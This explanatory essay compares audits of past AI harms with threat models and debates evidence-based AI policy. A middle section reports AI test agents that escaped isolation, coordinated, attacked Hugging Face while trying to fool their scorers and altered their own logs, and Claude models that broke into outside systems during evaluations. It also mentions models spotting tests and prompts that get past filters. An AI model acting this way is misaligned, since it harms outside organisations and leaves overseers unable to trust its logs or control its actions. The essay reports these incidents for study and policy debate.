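Another objection is that developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed them. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, urged the company to work with third parties on new tests, run more tests with people, and get independent risk assessments.

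Outside reviewers have had some access, and they haven't always agreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't easily tell who is right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers.

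Other reviewers had less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Hiring-software companies that pay their own auditors create the same kind of conflict of interest. Public bodies could do some of the testing instead. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government, though OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to Hindustan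 Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Threat models can also be hard to refute. When the 2025 trial found no significant benefit, worried people could say that the models weren't good enough yet, but they would have counted a significant benefit as support. Precautionary thresholds make refutation harder still, because a company can act on them without a positive result. And, as with impact assessments, a harm that never happens may have been prevented.

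The best reply is to state in advance what would count against the threat model. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis implies that 2026 models should help beginners most with planning the DNA task. If a larger trial with those models found no benefit even with planning, that would be strong evidence that beginners are a smaller danger than many people fear. A company can still take precautions without claiming to have proved anything, because precaution is a rule for acting under uncertainty.

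### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 companies disclosed a harm that had already happened. OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions on a computer, could hack into other software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

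The attack was not part of the agents' tasks, and their logged reasoning shows that agents recognised this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. This search led to the attack. Some agents also tried to alter the logs of their own activity, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

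Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had more access than most outside auditors, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

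OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

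In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed an incident from January 2026 that the company's first search had missed. The disclosure followed a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out. The search found no other cases as serious. Outside review is more important because a Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models, and METR is carrying out such a review.

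Public databases depend on such disclosures. The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates the breaches from April to July and so omits the one in January.

### From the incidents to larger harms

Safety researchers had long warned that an AI system might pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, but sceptics could reply that the evidence came from contrived experiments. The 2026 tests were also artificial, but they involved real break-ins at real organisations. The Hugging Face attack also confirms that large numbers of agents can cooperate without permission and try to tamper with the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that two disclosures don't establish an industry-wide pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

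The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often models do this. Six runs out of 141,006 is about four in 100,000, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of the other runs reached the internet. If most of them didn't, a model that can reach real systems may attack them far more often. All the tests ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products. The company says those filters would have blocked the behaviour, but outsiders haven't confirmed this.

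It is also unclear how models would behave if they had aims of their own. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing their own goals. Threat models in which AI escapes human control usually involve a system that has lasting goals and can keep going when people try to stop it. The incidents didn't establish either trait, though cooperation and altered logs would make such a system harder to stop. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal judgement about future systems, and it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the transcripts.

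Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic found this difference somewhat encouraging. But the comparison included only one run of the newest model, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's threat modelling. The company acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk and that it has to change how it models such threats. A threat model covers only the routes to harm that its makers have thought of, and Anthropic had missed one that ran through its own safety tests. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said its existing arguments would probably still have supported a rating of "very low", but that the disclosures had made it less certain.

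None of this bears directly on biological weapons, where the main question is how much a model helps a person who already intends harm. It is still unclear why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR says that to find out, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

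## What can past harms and threat models each establish about future systems?

An audit or a record of harm supports the claim that a system treated certain people a certain way at a certain time, while a threat model supports the claim that a harm would follow if certain conditions held. Anyone who uses either to argue about a system that has not been built yet has to add assumptions.

To carry an audit's finding forward, one has to assume that

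- the new system shares the cause of the old one's errors, and not just its maker or purpose
- the people who use the system, and the people it affects, behave much as before
- any serious harm was common and visible enough to enter the record.

To carry a threat model forward, one has to assume that

- each condition will come about, such as a person who wants to build a weapon and can get the materials
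- results from one model, often in a laboratory, hold for its successors
- the authors have left out no important route to the harm
- they have judged correctly how companies, police and governments would respond.

Threat modellers usually write at least some of their assumptions down. People who apply an old audit to new software often leave theirs unstated.

### Causes that recur

Past harms are most useful for prediction when researchers have found the cause and it lies outside the software. A more capable version of the hospital program that used cost as a stand-in for need would predict costs better but still pass over sick Black patients. Likewise, if a school trains new software to choose pupils for extra tutoring and uses teachers' past referrals as the measure of need, the software will probably miss the pupils whom teachers missed.

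A forecaster can reasonably expect trouble for groups that are scarce in the data, but cannot say how large the gap will be. Darker-skinned women were scarce in the standard face collections, yet the companies audited in Gender Shades cut the gap in their error rates within about a year. In résumé tests, the racial gap changed direction between generations of language models.

Evidence of weak redress probably applies best to future systems, because redress depends on the institution and stays weak when the software changes. Suppose a benefits program wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people, and an appeal takes two weeks. Together they go 2,000 weeks without money. If a better program makes only 100 such mistakes but appeals take two years, the total is 10,400 weeks. In the Dutch benefits scandal, more accurate software would not have changed the repayment rule or the courts' support for it.

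### Where the record runs out

Past harms can't include anything that earlier systems were unable to do. No audit in 2018 could have measured whether a chatbot's successors would break into other organisations' computers unasked, as AI agents did in 2026. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal applies this to deaths, arguing that AI has caused too few to establish a trend. Titotal adds that a trend would probably imply a tiny chance of human extinction, but would cover only today's technology.

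Scientists can sometimes project from small events to a large one that nobody has seen. They have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable model for projecting from wrongful arrests, or even from break-ins by AI agents, to a catastrophe.

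A good record can mislead when failures are rare. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. The paper argues that this record was one reason people neglected safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle that failed 28% of the time would have a 5% chance of surviving nine launches.

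The count of past disasters also left out the best evidence. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the same kind of rubber seal that failed in 1986, and engineers had warned against launching in the cold. They had something close to a threat model: a weak part, a condition that would weaken it further, and some physical evidence of damage. Near misses can inform a forecast even when no disaster has occurred, if someone records them.

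### Ten thousand tests without a failure

The calculation for Challenger works for any clean record. If a system fails at a rate $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 failures a day if people use the system 10 million times a day. The true rate may be zero, but showing that there is less than about one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure. A company could tolerate 3,000 failures a day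 if they were clumsy sentences, but not if they were useful answers about making a weapon.

Some industries require failure rates much lower than testing alone could demonstrate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the target in commercial aviation, where catastrophic failures should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers can instead fit two systems, either of which can fly the plane, and test each one. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Establishing each system's rate takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure.

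Multiplying the probabilities of getting past each obstacle in a threat model relies on the same logic, and the result is also far too optimistic if one fault can defeat several obstacles. For example, a developer may train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and also filter its answers. If a user finds wording that gets past both, the two measures together protect little better than one would. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI safety researchers lack the accident statistics and well-defined failures that aviation engineers have.

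Tests on AI models are often less independent than they look. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, which consist of 100 questions each asked 100 times. If the wording of the question decides whether the model fails, the tester has tried only 100 cases, and the failure rate across all questions could still be as high as 3%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that experts wrote to inform governments, finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model does behave differently in tests, a clean record sets a limit only on how often it fails in tests.

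Navaie writes that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. That is usually wrong. A model that hides its faults will pass, but so will a model without faults. If the faultless model always passes, a pass can't make deception more likely, and may leave its probability unchanged. If researchers treated every pass as suspicious, no test could count against their threat model.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

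Nobody can run enough tests to exclude every failure, so people have to decide how much risk to accept. A simple rule is to take a precaution when the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the precaution's cost:

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a city plans to automate benefit decisions. A serious failure would cost €20 million in repairs and wrongly stopped payments, and a careful pilot that would catch the failure costs €500,000. The pilot is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 2.5%. If the city puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is €2 million, four times the cost of the pilot.

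Few precautions work perfectly, so the probability in the rule should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk. If the pilot would catch only half of the serious failures, it is still justified at a 10% chance of failure, because it saves €1 million on average. At a 4% chance, it saves only €400,000 on average and is no longer justified.

Under this rule, the burden of proof also depends on the stakes. If the possible loss were €20 billion and the pilot still cost €500,000, the threshold would fall to one in 40,000. Someone who wanted to skip the pilot would need evidence that the risk was lower than that, which would take about 120,000 independent tests without a failure. If the possible loss were small and the precaution expensive, the person who wanted the precaution would have to justify it. Navaie similarly argues that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence the more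 severe and irreversible the failure would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that people who want governments to restrict AI development must justify their estimates of the risk, because governments shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The two positions differ partly because Navaie asks what a developer must show before calling a system safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask what a government must show before restricting development. The decision rule counts the downsides of both actions, so a ban on a useful system needs a larger expected harm to justify it than an accident-reporting requirement does.

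### When the probability is a guess

Applying the rule requires a probability, and there may be no good way to get one for unprecedented harms. Narayanan and Kapoor examine three ways a forecaster could justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction.

- From past cases. Car insurers do this with the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction has no similar cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people could lose control of an AI system.
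- From theory, as with asteroids. People have tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how many calculations a brain performs, but that requires shaky assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.
- From the forecaster's own judgement, which is then only as good as the evidence behind it.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on other questions, gave 0.38%. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1%, the median expert would take it and the median superforecaster would not, so the rule doesn't settle whether to take it. Some forecasts were much further apart. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the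 superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Forecasters' track records don't help much with rare risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

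The rule is also easy to abuse when the loss is enormous. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents every future life, then any precaution is worthwhile at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The same arithmetic can justify opposite policies, such as stopping AI because it might kill everyone, or speeding it up because it might prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone.

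They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, and that a policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair objection to their confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't weaken their criticism of the numbers.

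Another reader pointed out that the rule requires an estimate of a policy's effect, which a probability of doom alone doesn't provide. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as an ordinary part of selling them.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests a partial remedy, which is to separate randomness from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. You have seen two blank sides, so at most four sides could have stars, and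 what he calls Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance.

An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 25% might have strong evidence that divides 25 to 75, with no ignorance left. Or she might have almost no evidence, 0.1% in favour and 0.3% against, and be ignorant about the other 99.6%. Both give odds of one to three. If a precaution is worthwhile above 1%, the first expert should want it now. For the second, Belief (the evidence in favour) is 0.1% and Plausibility (everything except the evidence against) is 99.7%. The threshold falls between them, so the best use of money may be research that narrows the gap.

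Lohn's method shows the extent of our ignorance but can't remove it. He warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts disagree. Plausibility alone is also a poor guide to priorities, since an unstudied danger can score high just because there is little evidence against it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments considering AI rules face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

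The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and drops several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say that other bodies, such as a United Nations panel, will cover those. The choice is defensible, because the dilemma is most severe where evidence is scarcest. But a government reading only this report would learn little about the harms that auditors have documented best.

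The gap extends beyond safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which combines an expert survey with interviews, quotes a governance specialist who said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". A technical researcher described safety people as trying to get ahead of harms that seem likely but "haven't concretely materialized yet".

Some politicians and researchers have called for waiting for evidence before adopting AI policy. Casper and colleagues cite Governor Gavin Newsom and members of Congress from California, who opposed a state bill on catastrophic AI risks because nobody had observed such harms. They also cite a 2024 article by 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, similarly said there hadn't been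 "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. So people can demand more proof of well-documented disparities as well as of hypothetical disasters.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, such as openly racist statements, more than the subtle associations that remain after developers remove those statements. Most researchers come from a few countries, so they know the divisions of American society better than, say, caste in India. Technology companies also fund or employ much of the field.

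Anthropic's late discovery of its January 2026 break-in supports the point about disclosure. Until the company searched its records more widely, evidence was lacking partly because nobody had looked.

Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his words with recent statements about AI. But by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it, whereas the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI is thin. The comparison fits better when a company asks for more proof of a disparity that auditors have already measured several times.

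They also note that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI businesses that the original article didn't disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it.

Their most useful contribution is a distinction between rules on what developers may do, which they call substantive regulation, and rules on how developers do it, which they call process regulation. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 process measures, including a register of the largest models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. In February 2025 they counted nine as in force in the European Union and one, a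 government institute, in the United States. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have since begun to turn risk-management practices into law.

Many supporters of evidence-based policy accept much of this, and they also want governments to promote testing before release, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. The main remaining dispute is how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a product. The decision rule helps somewhat with that question. Under it, a reporting duty needs only a modest expected benefit because it imposes little burden, while stopping a product that millions of people use needs a much larger one.

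Process rules still have drawbacks, and companies can do the paperwork instead of acting. New York's hiring law is largely a process rule, and students who checked employers found that most had published nothing. Casper and colleagues want the public to see edited versions of companies' documents, regulators to see full ones, and courts to compare a defendant's practices with those of its competitors. They argue that without a legal duty companies have a reason not to write dangers down, and they quote legal advice that warns engineers about emails a plaintiff could use. A disclosure rule therefore yields evidence only if someone checks what companies submit and can penalise those that submit nothing.

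### Two communities and their evidence

Critics also question how AI safety researchers come to agree with one another. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces this community through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Many members hold ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and wealthy donors have helped the community grow. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how governments think about AI.

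A conclusion reached through a forum can be correct, and so can a well-funded idea. The criticism matters most when agreement between experts is used as evidence. If 100 forecasters learned about AI from the same essays and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same view reached separately by 100 people. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who fear AI are more likely to join the field, and that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

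Some replies come from people sympathetic to AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. Of the ten papers he checked on making models safe, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

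Navaie found no independent verification in a sample of ten safety papers, but because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share with independent verification runs up to 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study with a second coder. The pilot still makes it unlikely that most safety papers are independently checked, which is a serious weakness in a field whose claims concern things that outsiders can't easily observe.

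Ethics researchers also share a culture, with their own conferences and assumptions about which harms matter. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compared AI safety and ethics research by having a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

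The difference between 11% and 78% comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to count a paper as ethics if it studied harms to people and groups, and as safety if it studied the control or misuse of highly capable systems. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would therefore usually have counted as ethics. They also gave the model only titles and abstracts. The reliance on automated metrics is more telling, because nothing in the definition of safety excludes studies of users. It suggests that most safety papers contain little direct evidence about how using a system affects people.

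### The two standards compared

| | Audit or record of harm | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | This system treated these people this way at this time | This harm would follow if these conditions held |
| What would refute it | A repeat of the test, on the same version and similar people, with a different result | Proof that a necessary condition fails, such as a large trial in which a model gives no help. A year without disaster refutes little |
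| Who can check it | Outsiders with the data, or with access while the version still exists | Mostly developers and the specialists they invite, because some details are dangerous to publish |
| Typical error | Treating an old or narrow result as general, or overlooking harms that nobody recorded | Missing a route to the harm, or trusting a guessed probability |
| Who pays if it understates the harm | The people whom the system scores, often without their knowledge | People who may never have used the system, possibly in very large numbers |
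| Who pays if it overstates the harm | The company, and people for whom the system would have decided better than a human | Users whose legitimate work gets blocked, and developers under needless restrictions |

The people who judge evidence from past harms or threat models rarely suffer the consequences of their errors. A company that sets its own threshold for dangerous capabilities would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, which is the main argument for letting outsiders check the threshold. An employer that accepts a weak audit loses little when a good applicant never hears back.

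Developers can also set thresholds with planned responses for documented harms, but they seldom do. Silva and Oduro report that most companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. They mention two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. A hiring software vendor could go further and commit to suspending its model for any job in which selection rates violate the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin. Outsiders could check that commitment using only selection rates, but no one can check a commitment about a biological weapon that way.
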